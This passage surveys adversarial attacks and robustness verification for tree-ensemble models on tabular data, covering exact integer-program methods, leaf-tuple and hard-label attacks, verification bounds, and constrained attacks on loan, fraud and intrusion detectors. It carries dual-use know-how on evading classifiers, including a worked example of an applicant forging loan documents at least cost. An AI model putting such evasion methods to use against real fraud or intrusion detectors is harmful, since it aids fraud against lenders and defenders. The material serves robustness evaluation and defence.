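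The program has one binary variable for each threshold. Let y3 be 1 if the applicant has more than 3 years in the job and 0 otherwise, and define y6, s1 and s4 in the same way for 6 years and for savings of $1,000 and $4,000. Someone with more than 6 years also has more than 3, so the program requires y6 ≤ y3, and s4 ≤ s1 for the same reason. Nine of the 16 combinations remain, one for each cell.

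Each leaf also has a variable, and exactly one leaf in each tree must be active, with the value 1. In T1 and T2, the active leaf follows directly from y3 and s4. T3 has three leaves if it checks years first: u (at most 6 years), v (more than 6 years and savings of at most 1) and w (more than 6 years and savings above 1). These constraints make its active leaf agree with the thresholds:

u + v + w = 1, v + w = y6, v ≤ 1 − s1, w ≤ s1

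The misclassification constraint requires the lender to approve:

(2·y3 − 1) + (2·s4 − 1) + 2v − 0.5(u + w) > 0

Under the L1 norm, the solver minimizes

3·y3 + 3·y6 + 1·s1 + 3·s4

because passing the first threshold on years costs 3 and passing the second costs another 3, while the two thresholds on savings cost 1 and another 3. Three cells satisfy all the constraints:

| Cell | Variables equal to 1 | Score | L1 cost |
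|---|---|---|---|
| Region A, 3 to 6 years | y3, s1, s4 | +1.5 | 7 |
| Region A, more than 6 years | y3, y6, s1, s4 | +1.5 | 10 |
| Region B | y3, y6 | +2 | 6 |

So r* is 6, in region B. For the L2 norm, only the weights change. The squared cost is 9·y3 + 27·y6 + 1·s1 + 15·s4, which gives 25 for region A and 36 for region B, so r* is 5. The L∞ norm needs one extra variable that is at least as large as the change in each feature, and the solver minimizes that variable. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver reports that no solution exists, no adversarial example exists.

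To avoid checking the cells one by one, a solver first lets the binary variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. It then fixes variables to 0 or 1 in turn and drops any branch whose objective value is already higher than that of the best solution so far. In the loan example, the fractional optimum sets y3, y6 and v to 5/9 and has an objective value of 3.33. This is a lower bound on r*, but it is little more than half the true value.

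Kantchelian and colleagues used the method on 100 images of handwritten 2s and 6s. They compared a boosted model of 1,000 trees and a random forest with five other kinds of classifier, and the two tree ensembles were the least robust under all four norms. Part of this gap may come from the methods, because the solver found the true r* for the trees, while gradient descent gave only upper bounds for the neural network and one type of support vector machine. But the linear models also had exact values and were still more robust than the trees, so the methods don't explain the whole gap.

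### Hard in general, easy in special cases

Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into trees. A 3-SAT puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". For a puzzle with m clauses, they build one tree per clause. Each tree returns −m for the one combination that makes its clause false and +1 for everything else. The total score is m if every clause holds and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any clause fails. Finding any row with a positive score therefore solves the puzzle, so the problem is hard even without the requirement to find the nearest such row.

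The proof concerns trees that someone has constructed to be hard. Trained ensembles may be easier, and some kinds certainly are.

For a single tree, the attacker can measure the distance to each leaf's box. A feature needs no change if its value is already inside the box's range, and otherwise it has to move to the nearer end of that range. The distance to the closest leaf with a different label is r*, the smallest possible change. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that finding r* this way takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

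The smallest change is also easy to find under the L∞ norm for boosted stumps, which are trees with a single comparison. Each stump depends on one feature and L∞ limits each feature separately, so the attacker can choose the best value of each feature within its permitted range and add up the results. Without T3, the loan model consists of two stumps. At a limit of 3.5, the best values give +1 for years and −1 for savings, which is not enough. Just above 4, both give +1, so r* is 4. Under L1, the features share one limit, and choosing which thresholds to pass becomes a knapsack problem, which is hard in general.

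According to Chen and colleagues, exact verification takes polynomial time in the number of trees when the number of features is fixed. But the exponent is the number of features, so this doesn't help much with HIGGS, which has 28.

### Changing one leaf at a time

When the exact method is too slow, an attacker with white-box access can still search much better than one who sees only labels. Zhang and colleagues search over leaf tuples. A leaf tuple lists the leaf that a row reaches in each tree, and it is valid if the boxes of those leaves share at least one point. These boxes intersect in another box, so the distance from the original row to the nearest point of a valid tuple is quick to compute.

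The attack starts from an adversarial row and looks at the valid tuples that differ from the current one in a single leaf. It discards those with the original label, moves to the remaining one closest to the original row, and repeats until none is closer than the current tuple. It only has to consider trees whose thresholds keep the current row from moving closer. On a handwritten-digit model, that left about 370 candidates per round over about 160 rounds. Checking all the candidates in a round takes about as much work as one ordinary prediction, while Sign-OPT makes 200 predictions per round.

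A single leaf change can move the row a long way, so the attack can get past places where a walk along the boundary would have to move away from the original row first. It can still get stuck. Suppose it has reached region B in the loan model and is minimizing the L2 distance. The current leaves are "years > 3", "savings ≤ 4" and v, and there are four possible changes:

| Leaf change | Resulting conditions | Result |
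|---|---|---|
| T1 to "years ≤ 3" | years ≤ 3 and years > 6 | invalid |
| T2 to "savings > 4" | savings > 4 and savings ≤ 1 | invalid |
| T3 to u | 3 < years ≤ 6, savings ≤ 4 | −0.5, refused |
| T3 to w | years > 6, 1 < savings ≤ 4 | −0.5, refused |

None of them keeps the approval, so the attack stops at a distance of 6. Changing two leaves at once, T2 to "savings > 4" and T3 to u, leads to region A, where the distance is 5. Under the L1 norm, the problem is reversed. An attack in region A stops at 7 and never finds region B, where the distance is 6.

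For this reason, Zhang and colleagues run the attack from 20 random adversarial rows and keep the best result. If the starts were spread evenly over the legal directions in the loan example, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one of the 20 led to region B. When a run gets stuck, the attack tries up to 300 random shifts of some features and continues if one produces a closer adversarial row.

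Searching larger neighbourhoods would get stuck less often but take longer. One alternative can move the input into any leaf of any tree, even if this changes which leaves it reaches in the other trees. On the digit model, it reached a mean L2 distance of 0.081 in 2.37 seconds per image, while the leaf-tuple attack without its random shifts reached 0.108 in 0.105 seconds. A simpler search that crosses one threshold at a time was slightly faster but ended at 0.229.

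### The 2020 comparison with exact distances

Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump, Andriushchenko and Hein's Cube attack, and a region-based attack by Yang and others. Cube resembles Square Attack. It moves a few random features at a time to the edge of the permitted range and keeps the change if it reduces the original class's lead. Measuring that lead requires scores, so Cube isn't a hard-label attack. The region-based attack uses the training data as well as the model. It searches only the cells that contain a training row of another class and moves to the nearest of those cells.

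The targets were XGBoost models with ordinary training, and every feature was scaled to run from 0 to 1. These are the mean L∞ distances:

| Dataset | Features | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Region-based | Cube | Leaf-tuple | Exact r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 10 | .258 | .256 | .247 | .530 | .235 | .222 |
| diabetes | 8 | .083 | .078 | .113 | .080 | .059 | .056 |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | .043 | .043 | .074 | .035 | .033 | .031 |
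| HIGGS | 28 | .009 | .012 | .099 | .005 | .004 | .004 |
| covtype | 54 | .047 | .074 | .086 | .036 | .032 | .028 |
| webspam | 254 | .013 | .023 | .051 | .003 | .001 | .0008 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 784 | .480 | .277 | .963 | .143 | .097 | .065 |
| MNIST | 784 | .195 | .117 | .983 | .056 | .029 | .014 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | .155 | .065 | .607 | .038 | .028 | .013 |

Changes of 1.4% of a pixel's range are enough, on average, to make the MNIST model misclassify an image, but a tester who relied on Sign-OPT would conclude that the model tolerates changes of about 20%.

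The averages cover 500 test rows, or the whole test set for the two smallest datasets. The exact method was so slow on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, covtype and HIGGS that its averages there cover only 50 rows. On MNIST it took 375 seconds per image, compared with 3.7 for Sign-OPT, 4.4 for Cube and 0.24 for the leaf-tuple attack. On HIGGS it took 52 minutes per row, compared with 0.47 seconds for Sign-OPT, 0.16 for HopSkipJump, 0.86 for Cube and 0.04 for the leaf-tuple attack. (HopSkipJump's time on MNIST is uncertain. The table of results gives 28.7 seconds, with a note that it fluctuates, and the introduction gives 1.8.)

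The gap between the label-only attacks' distances and r* depends mostly on the number of features. On the four models with at least 254 features, Sign-OPT's mean distance is 7 to 16 times r*. On the other five, it is at most 2.3 times r*. For HopSkipJump, the ratio is 4 to 29 on the first group and at most 3 on the second. The number of trees doesn't explain this, since the webspam model in the first group has only 100 trees and the HIGGS model in the second has 300.

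This fits how these attacks choose a direction, since an estimate from a given number of labels becomes less accurate as the number of features grows. An attacker who knows the thresholds can instead see which pixels are just short of a threshold and which way to move them. Even the leaf-tuple attack does worse with many features, though its distance is never much more than twice r*.

The region-based attack fails on images because the nearest training image of another digit almost always has some pixel that is black where the original is white, so the L∞ distance is close to 1. On the breast-cancer data, which has only ten features, it does slightly better than both label-only attacks. Cube comes last there, with more than twice the exact distance, and Zhang and colleagues warn that Cube can be unreliable on some datasets.

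The MNIST gap is even larger under the L2 norm, where Sign-OPT's mean distance is 1.20 and r* is 0.043, a ratio of 28. Small unnecessary changes to many pixels add up under this norm, and moving all 784 pixels by 0.04 gives a distance of 1.12. In 2018, the OPT attack reached a distance of 0.55 on a different boosted digit model, and a large part of that was probably avoidable too.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the label-only attacks, which had one start each, while Cube and the leaf-tuple attack had 20. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave four of the attacks between 1 and 40 starts. The leaf-tuple attack needed only a few to find small distances, and it remained much faster. Still, the .195 figure comes from one fairly short run of Sign-OPT, so an attacker using only labels may be able to find a smaller change.

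### Proving that no closer example exists

A year before that comparison, Chen and colleagues computed lower bounds on r*. Their method checks a distance ε by discarding every leaf whose box is farther than ε from the original row, then computing an upper bound on the score that the remaining leaves can produce. If that upper bound is below zero, no row within ε can get a refused applicant approved. A binary search finds the largest ε that passes this check.

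The simplest bound adds up the best leaf of each tree. For the loan model with no limit on the change, this gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The true maximum is 2, because the +1 from T2 requires savings above 4 and the +2 from T3 requires savings of at most 1. Chen and colleagues tighten the bound by merging trees. Merging T2 and T3 leaves only the pairs of leaves whose boxes overlap:

- T2's +1 with a −0.5 from T3, which gives 0.5
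- T2's −1 with the +2 from T3, which gives 1
- T2's −1 with a −0.5 from T3, which gives −1.5

The best pair gives 1, and adding 1 from T1 gives the correct maximum of 2.

Merging works well because the regions are boxes. If every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a common point, so the method only has to check pairs. In graph terms, each leaf is a node, an edge joins two leaves whose boxes overlap, and a valid tuple is a clique with one leaf from each tree. Merging all the trees would give the exact answer but can take exponential time. The method can stop after any round and still have a valid bound.

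Chen and colleagues compared this bound with the fractional version of the integer program, the exact r* and the OPT attack, again under L∞:

| Dataset | Fractional program | Merged boxes | Exact r* | OPT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | .064 | .208 | .210 | .221 |
| covtype | .005 | .022 | .028 | .058 |
| HIGGS | .00035 | .0022 | .0028 | .015 |
| webspam | .0002 | .0005 | .00076 | .027 |
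| MNIST | .003 | .011 | .011 | .070 |

On all nine of their models, merging gave a lower bound of at least 66% of r*. The fractional program gave a far smaller bound and was almost as slow as the exact method. On HIGGS, merging took 1.29 seconds per row and the exact method 68 minutes. For most of these models, the lower bound from merging estimates r* much better than a label-only attack does.

Zhang and colleagues later attacked the same models, so the two sets of results can be compared. On MNIST, the OPT attack reached .070, much better than the .195 from the newer Sign-OPT, but took three times as long. The two exact averages for HIGGS, .0028 and .004, each come from 50 rows and depend heavily on which rows were chosen, so the apparent tie there between the leaf-tuple attack and the exact method is doubtful. Under the L1 norm, where both averages cover 50 rows, the attack reached .016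 and r* was .013. Without its random shifts, the attack also ended with a leaf tuple that typically differed from the best one in 23 of the 300 trees.

### Faster verification and repeated attacks

Each round of merging takes much more computation than the last, so the method often stops after a few rounds with a loose bound. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) replaced merging with a guided search called Veritas. Veritas builds a leaf tuple one tree at a time and ranks each partial tuple by an optimistic estimate: the score so far plus the value of the best compatible leaf in each remaining tree.

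When Veritas searches for the loan model's highest score, its estimate starts at 4 and stays there after it picks the +1 leaf of T1. Picking the +1 leaf of T2 lowers the estimate to 1.5, because T3 can then give only −0.5. Picking the −1 leaf of T2 lowers it only to 2, so Veritas continues from there and adds the +2 from T3, which gives the maximum score of 2. The best estimate is never below the true maximum, so it is a valid upper bound even if the search stops early. Veritas can also complete some tuples sooner by giving the estimate less weight. These tuples correspond to actual rows, which the lender can inspect or add to its training data.

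On a digit classifier with 50 trees of depth 5, Devos and colleagues looked for the nearest adversarial example in 1,260 cases, each targeting a chosen wrong digit. Veritas proved its answer optimal in 99% of them. For 59% of the individual bounds, it was more than 1,000 times faster than merging. This model is small, and on harder questions about larger models, Veritas often returned a range instead of an exact answer.

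A lender usually wants to test thousands of rows, and searches on different rows tend to change the same features. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, generated 10,000 adversarial examples each for a digit model and a webspam model. Fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the examples. Their method identifies these commonly changed features from the first few searches, holds all the others fixed and removes the branches that this makes unreachable. Any adversarial example for the smaller model also works on the full one.

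However, a failed search on the smaller model doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. Suppose the lender holds savings fixed at zero and looks for an approved row within an L∞ distance of 5. The search finds nothing because region B is 6 away and region A, though only 4 away, can only be reached by changing savings. Cascioli and colleagues therefore offer a mixed version that returns to the full model whenever the fast search fails or runs out of time. Their two versions made the exact method and Veritas 7.7 times faster on average, and up to 35 times faster. The mixed version is guaranteed to find an adversarial example within the chosen distance if the full search can find one, but not necessarily the nearest one, so a lender that wants r* still needs the full search.

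Large models remain hard to verify. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and that the time grew exponentially with model size. Boosted trees took about a tenth as long as random forests. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with the exact method, which on HIGGS took 21 seconds per row for a random forest and 52 minutes for a boosted model with the same number and depth of trees. The 2025 study tuned its models for accuracy and robustness, and notes that tree depth and the number of trees may explain some of the time differences. Neither result settles which kind of ensemble is easier to verify.

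### Searching the whole input space

The distance r* describes one row at a time, but some newer work looks for unstable behaviour anywhere in the input space. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) searches for places where the output goes up and then down, or down and then up, as a single feature increases slightly. The loan model does this on a larger scale as the savings of an applicant with seven years in the job pass 1,000 and then 4,000 dollars. The magnitude of a glitch is the smaller of the two jumps in the output divided by the distance between the outer points. Here the score falls by 2.5 and rises by 2 over a range of 3 thousand dollars, so the magnitude is about 0.67.

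Glitches can mislead a hard-label attack's search along a ray, as region B does in the loan model. Chandra and colleagues used an integer program to look for glitches and found them in almost every model they examined. The program could usually handle up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 within about an hour and a half. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped and rose again within a tiny range of one measurement of cell shape, and three oncologists confirmed that this was an error. But finding a glitch somewhere in the input space doesn't show how often an attack on a real row would run into one.

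They also examined the ijcnn1 model from the 2019 and 2020 comparisons and found 258 cases where a small change to a test row flipped the label. In 35 of them, the nearby training rows had mixed labels, so a sharp change was expected. In 137, the nearby training rows all had the same label, which suggests a fault in the model. The other 86 had too few nearby training rows to tell. A small r* can therefore mean that a row lies close to the boundary between two classes, rather than that the model has a defect.

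Other researchers count unstable regions instead of looking for one example. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) treats robustness over the whole input space as a form of fairness. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the cells from which changing only chosen features can shift the score by more than a set amount. In the loan model, changing only savings can shift the score by more than 2 from two of the nine cells, both with more than 6 years in the job. Their tool, XCount, estimates such counts within a stated error and confidence. They tested it on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. Most of the models in the 2020 comparison are larger than any they tested.

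## What counts as an adversarial example in a table

The exact L2 distance from the refused applicant at (0, 0) to approval is 5, but researchers first used this kind of measure for images. They look for the smallest change to a picture because a small change is hard to see. They also treat all pixels alike, accept nearly any combination of pixel values as a possible picture, and assume that a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after the change. Each of these assumptions can fail for a row of data.

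### Small changes and noticeable ones

Most people can compare two pictures and say whether one looks altered. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) describes a fraud detector that uses only a transaction's amount and the device it came from. It is hard to say whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is perceptible. The fraudster may not care how large the change looks, because she is better off getting $2,000 past the detector than $200.

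Someone may still read the application, though. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, consider a customer who files false information to get a loan. They assume that a bank's expert checks a few important columns, such as income, and barely looks at the rest. The customer should therefore make her changes in the columns that the expert ignores. They measure how noticeable a change r is by

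d(r) = ‖r ⊙ v‖²

where v holds one importance weight for each feature and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

In the loan example, which region is nearer depends on the weights. If the loan officer checks savings twice as closely as years in the job, region A is at a weighted L2 distance of 8.54 and region B is at 6. If she checks years twice as closely as savings, region A is at 7.21 and region B is at 12.

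Ballet and his co-authors weighted each feature by its correlation with the label. Their attack, LowProFool, follows the gradient of a neural network while keeping the weighted change small. It fooled the network about 95% of the time on three of four credit datasets and 86% of the time on the fourth. Its changes were 1.7 times as large as those of DeepFool, a standard image attack, but smaller under the weighted norm. LowProFool doesn't work on a GBDT, but the weighted norm can still be used. An attacker can multiply each column by its weight and then run any hard-label attack with the ordinary norm.

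Nobody knows whether these weights match what a loan officer looks at. Ballet and his co-authors chose correlation for its simplicity. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *TabularBench* that researchers have not tested measures of imperceptibility against human judgement or against each other. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) does compare attacks on four numerical properties, such as how much they change columns that normally vary little. LowProFool was the most noticeable of the three attacks that had no fixed limit on the size of the change, although it was the one designed to be inconspicuous.

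Attack designers also disagree about which columns to change. The benchmark *TabAttackBench* (2025) still treats imperceptibility as part of the attacker's aim, but it describes one attack that does the opposite of LowProFool and changes the most influential features.

### Distances between unlike columns

Unlike pixels, years and dollars have different units, so researchers usually rescale the columns before measuring distances. A common method maps the smallest value of each column in the data to 0 and the largest to 1. Suppose the lender's customers have between 0 and 40 years in the job and between 0 and 100 thousand dollars in savings. Region A is then at (0.075, 0.04) and region B at (0.15, 0), so region A is nearer under L1, L2 and L∞. If the richest customer had only 10 thousand dollars, region A would be at (0.075, 0.4), and region B would be nearer under all three norms.

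The model makes the same predictions in both cases, but one rich customer in the data can change r* and which region contains the nearest adversarial example.

Distance is harder to define for categorical columns. Suppose the lender also asks whether the loan is for a car, a house or a business. Software often stores the answer as three columns of zeros and ones (one-hot encoding), so "car" becomes (1, 0, 0) and "house" becomes (0, 1, 0). Every switch between two purposes then has an L2 size of √2, even though switching from a car to a house might only require ticking a different box, while switching to a business might require forging a business plan.

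A ray from one purpose to another passes through points such as (0.5, 0.5, 0), which no applicant can submit, so a hard-label attacker can't measure g along it. She can instead fix the categories, search over the numerical columns, and repeat the search for other combinations of categories, though each repeat adds queries.

### Rows that cannot exist

Whole numbers cause a similar problem. Suppose the lender's form accepts only whole years and whole thousands of dollars. An L2 attack on the original model ends just past the corner of region A, at a point such as (3.001, 4.001). The form rounds this to (3, 4), which the lender refuses. The nearest rows that the lender accepts and approves are farther away:

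| Approved row | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5), region A | 2 | 9 | 6.40 | 5 |
| (7, 0), region B | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Rounding doesn't always undo an attack, because tree libraries often place a threshold halfway between two training values. If the threshold is 3.5 years, an attack that stopped at 3.501 would keep the approval after the value is rounded to 4.

Rounding to whole numbers also interferes with the small turns of the ray that the OPT attack and Sign-OPT rely on. At a distance of 5.66, the rows at 45° and 45.3° both round to (4, 4), so both queries return the same label. The attacker can't tell the two directions apart and has to make larger turns.

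Some columns, called immutable, cannot change. If the applicant can't change her years in the job, the best score she can reach is −0.5, however much she saves, so no adversarial example exists. If she can't change her savings, she can reach only region B, at a distance of 6. Other columns can move in only one direction. In the botnet data that *TabularBench* uses, an attacker can add network connections but can't reduce their number.

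A model that used only immutable features would have no valid adversarial examples. To measure how much accuracy such a model would lose, Kireev and colleagues blanked out every column that their attacker could change. Accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3% on a dataset of Twitter bots, but it fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on card fraud and from 68.0% to 55.6% on home loans, where the attacker could change 28 of the 33 features.

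Columns can also depend on each other. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the example of a loan's monthly instalment I, which follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. An attack that extends the loan to 60 months also has to lower the instalment to $222.44. Otherwise the row's values are inconsistent, and a simple check will catch it.

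*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) puts all such rules into the definition of the attack. With labels of +1 and −1, the attacker looks for

min ‖δ‖₂ subject to y · f(x + δ) < 0 and g_j(x + δ) ≤ b_j for every rule j

Here g_j is a formula over the features, not the boundary distance g(θ). The two rules "years ≤ 0" and "−years ≤ 0" freeze the applicant's years at zero. Each rule can only remove candidate rows, so the distance stays the same or grows. A lender with white-box access can add many of these rules to the integer program that computes r*. Freezing the years sets two of the program's binary variables to zero, and the solver then reports that no solution exists. The instalment formula is harder to add because it isn't linear.

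Lenders often compute further columns from an applicant's answers, such as the ratio of debt to income. An attacker who works through a web form may not know what these columns are, but the lender's software computes them from her answers, so they always agree with what she entered. This is an advantage over editing the model's input directly, which can leave the columns inconsistent with the answers.

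### Searching among valid rows

One way to respect the rules is to run an ordinary attack and repair the result. Simonetto and colleagues tried this on a neural network trained to spot botnet traffic. Projected gradient descent changed the network's label for every row, but none of the changed rows obeyed the rules. A solver then found a valid row near each one, but the network gave every repaired row its original label.

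Their own attack, MoEvA2, includes the rules in the search. It is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidate rows, combines and mutates them, and retains the best. The search aims to reduce the size of the change, a penalty for broken rules, and the model's probability for the original class. For example, if the instalment should be $222.44 but the row still contains $332.14, the penalty grows with the $109.70 gap. The population starts as copies of the original row because that row satisfies every rule. The attack works on trees because it needs no gradient, but it does need the model's probability, so it isn't a hard-label attack.

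Simonetto and colleagues ran it on four random forests, next to an earlier attack by Papernot:

| Dataset | Papernot, any flip | Papernot, valid flip | MoEvA2, any flip | MoEvA2, valid flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 11.9% | 0% | 61.8% | 41.5% |
| Botnet traffic | 13.0% | 0% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| Malware | 52.0% | 0% | 100% | 39.3% |
| Phishing addresses | 11.3% | 8.5% | 32.1% | 31.9% |

The attack produced valid adversarial examples for only 5.4% of rows against the botnet forest, but succeeded on every row against the neural network for the same data. The forest may be more robust, or its output may be too flat to guide a genetic algorithm's search.

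A test can overstate or understate a model's vulnerability depending on how it treats invalid rows. In the loan form with whole numbers, the nearest valid approved row is (4, 5), at an L2 distance of 6.40. Suppose an attack ignores the whole-number rule and ends at (3.001, 4.001). If the test allows changes up to 6 and counts every flipped label, this is recorded as a success, even though no valid attack exists within that limit. With a limit of 6.5 and invalid rows counted as failures, the same attack is recorded as a failure, even though (4, 5) is within reach.

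*TabularBench* counts invalid rows as failures and warns that ignoring the rules makes models look too robust. It covers five datasets and more than 200 models, all neural networks. For models with ordinary training, it reports no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the rules and robustness to attacks that obey them. A lender that picks the model most robust to the first kind of attack may therefore pick one that is vulnerable to the second.

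### An intrusion detector tested both ways

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* addresses the opposite error, counting impossible rows as successes. It presents AURORA, a testing tool that discounts an attack's success rate when the changed rows are far from the originals. The test case is the CatBoost intrusion detector on which HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack produced absurd values. The detector's four features are the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, and two categorical features, the protocol and the state of the connection.

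The untargeted attacks on 1,000 rows gave these results:

| Attack | Median distance | Predictions changed | After the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, as published | 147.2 | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| Boundary Attack, as published | 147.2 | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| HopSkipJump, rows made legal | 4.0 | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack, rows made legal | 2.0 | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| A2PM | 2.05 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
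| ZOO, either version | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The 0.12% is easy to misread as the share of valid rows. AURORA computes a threshold for plausible changes, here about 4.03, and multiplies the success rate by a factor that shrinks as the median distance exceeds it. At a distance of 147.2 the factor is about 0.0014, and 81.8% times 0.0014 is 0.12%. The calculation doesn't say how many of the rows were valid. (The 10.2% for Boundary Attack must be a mistake, because the discount can only lower a rate.)

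The threshold is also loose for categorical changes. It allows 2 for each categorical column, which is the full distance added by switching a category, plus about 0.03 for the two numerical columns together. An attack can therefore replace both the protocol and the connection state, even when each switch counts in full. The legal version of HopSkipJump seems to have done this in a typical successful row, since its median distance is 4.0.

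"Legal" here means only that byte counts are whole numbers and that each categorical column has one value. AURORA doesn't check whether values in different columns are compatible. For example, a UDP flow in the state "reset" would pass these checks, but it is impossible because UDP, a protocol without formal connections, has no reset signal. The researchers list dependencies between features as future work.

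They also made the rows legal only after each attack finished. As with the repaired botnet rows, this can undo the attack, so the 42.9% is probably less than HopSkipJump could achieve by searching among legal rows from the start. The researchers suggest checking the rules at every step instead.

A2PM, the most successful attack, comes from the same research group in Porto. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) introduced it, and João Vitorino and Isabel Praça are also among the four people behind AURORA. A2PM changes numerical columns at random within the range seen for the row's class and replaces categorical values with combinations that occur in the data. It stops when new changes no longer fool the model. The researchers set its options for this dataset by hand but ran the original versions of the other attacks with default settings.

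The comparison therefore favours A2PM, but its 89.2% is still a poor result for the detector. A median distance of 2.05 means that changing one category and slightly adjusting a number was typically enough. A2PM took 0.17 seconds for all 1,000 rows, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes.

AURORA's overall score runs from 0 to 100, where higher means more robust. The detector scores 65, which AURORA labels "robust", when results are averaged over A2PM and the legal versions of the other attacks. It scores 13, or "not robust", when only the most successful attack of each type counts. The lower score is the better measure because an attacker can choose her method. ZOO never fooled the detector, so including it raises the average without making the detector any safer. With the original attacks, the two scores are 83 and 73, and the researchers warn that a user could mistake such a model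 for a robust one.

### Boosted trees next to foundation models

Djilani and colleagues used three *TabularBench* datasets and kept their rules, so their results allow a fairer comparison between boosted trees and newer models. The attack first follows a constrained gradient and then runs the genetic search from MoEvA2. On trees, only the genetic search applies. The table shows the percentage of positive-class rows that each model classified correctly before and after the attack:

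| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

XGBoost does about as badly as the two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. It is clearly worse than both on phishing and slightly better on intensive care. (The paper's introduction gives TabPFNv2 8.5% on credit instead of 9.0%.) STG, a neural network that learns to ignore some input columns, does far better on all three datasets. TabPFNv2 is now several versions old, and newer versions may behave differently.

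The random forest's 27.5% on credit is misleading. When Djilani and colleagues tested the forest on adversarial rows made for VIME, another neural network, it classified only 6.5% correctly, so the direct attack had missed most of the adversarial examples. The same rows brought XGBoost to 10.2%, almost exactly its result under direct attack. The forest's apparent advantage over XGBoost on this dataset therefore comes from a weak attack.

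Longer searches also find more adversarial examples. On the phishing data, extending the genetic search from 50 to 200 rounds cut the accuracy of both foundation models by more than half. The table uses 100 rounds, so its accuracy figures for these models may be too high.

Djilani and colleagues also tried replacing some of a foundation model's labelled example rows with adversarial ones. In their best result on the credit data, this raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%. An STG network trained on adversarial rows reached 81.5%.

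The model for the intensive-care data predicts whether a patient will survive, and the attack makes it predict survival for patients who died. It's hard to think of anyone who would gain from this, so such an attack is unlikely in practice. The result is still some evidence of how the model reacts to measurement errors.

### What a change costs and what it earns

Kireev and her colleagues argue that the attacker's costs and gains should replace distance altogether. They add up the cost of each changed feature and subtract the total from what the attacker gains:

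c(x, x′) = Σ c_i(x_i, x′_i), u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here g is the gain in money, and the attacker goes ahead only if the utility u reaches a minimum profit. Raising a value can cost more than lowering it, and switching a category can be assigned its real cost.

Suppose the applicant plans to lie on the form with whole numbers, and approval is worth $3,000 to her. Forged papers might cost $100 for each claimed year and $500 for each claimed thousand in savings, or the other way round:

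| Claimed row | Cost if savings are expensive to fake | Profit | Cost if years are expensive to fake | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5), region A | $2,900 | $100 | $2,500 | $500 |
| (7, 0), region B | $700 | $2,300 | $3,500 | −$500 |

With the second set of prices, she wouldn't use region B, even though the model would approve her there. If a forged letter costs the same however many years it claims, the total cost depends mostly on how many columns she changes, as with L0.

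To find profitable rows, Kireev and her colleagues use a search that, like MoEvA2, needs the model's scores. It changes one feature at a time, always choosing the change that raises the score most per dollar. A single change can be any size, so the search can leave a cell even though the score is flat inside it. If each year and each thousand dollars costs the same to change, the search goes from (0, 0) to (7, 0) in one step, because adding seven years raises the score by 4.5 and no other single change raises it as much per unit of cost.

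They tested it on logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet, a neural network. Every attack setting they tried had some success on undefended models. On card fraud, the attacker could change only the card type, the email domain and the device, and made between $10 and $125 per successful attack, depending on the model. On home loans, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000, presumably because the gain is the loan itself. The greedy search usually found the cheapest possible attack, and its median cost matched the minimum, but in a few cases the attack it found cost more than 100 times as much as necessary.

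These profits depend on prices that the researchers had to estimate and that a defender would also have to guess. Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound on these costs is enough, since a model that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one with higher costs. Their cost formula covers the changes but not the queries needed to find them. If each query costs a dollar in fees or fake accounts, a hard-label attack with 30,000 queries would cost $30,000, which would use up the gain from most card fraud.

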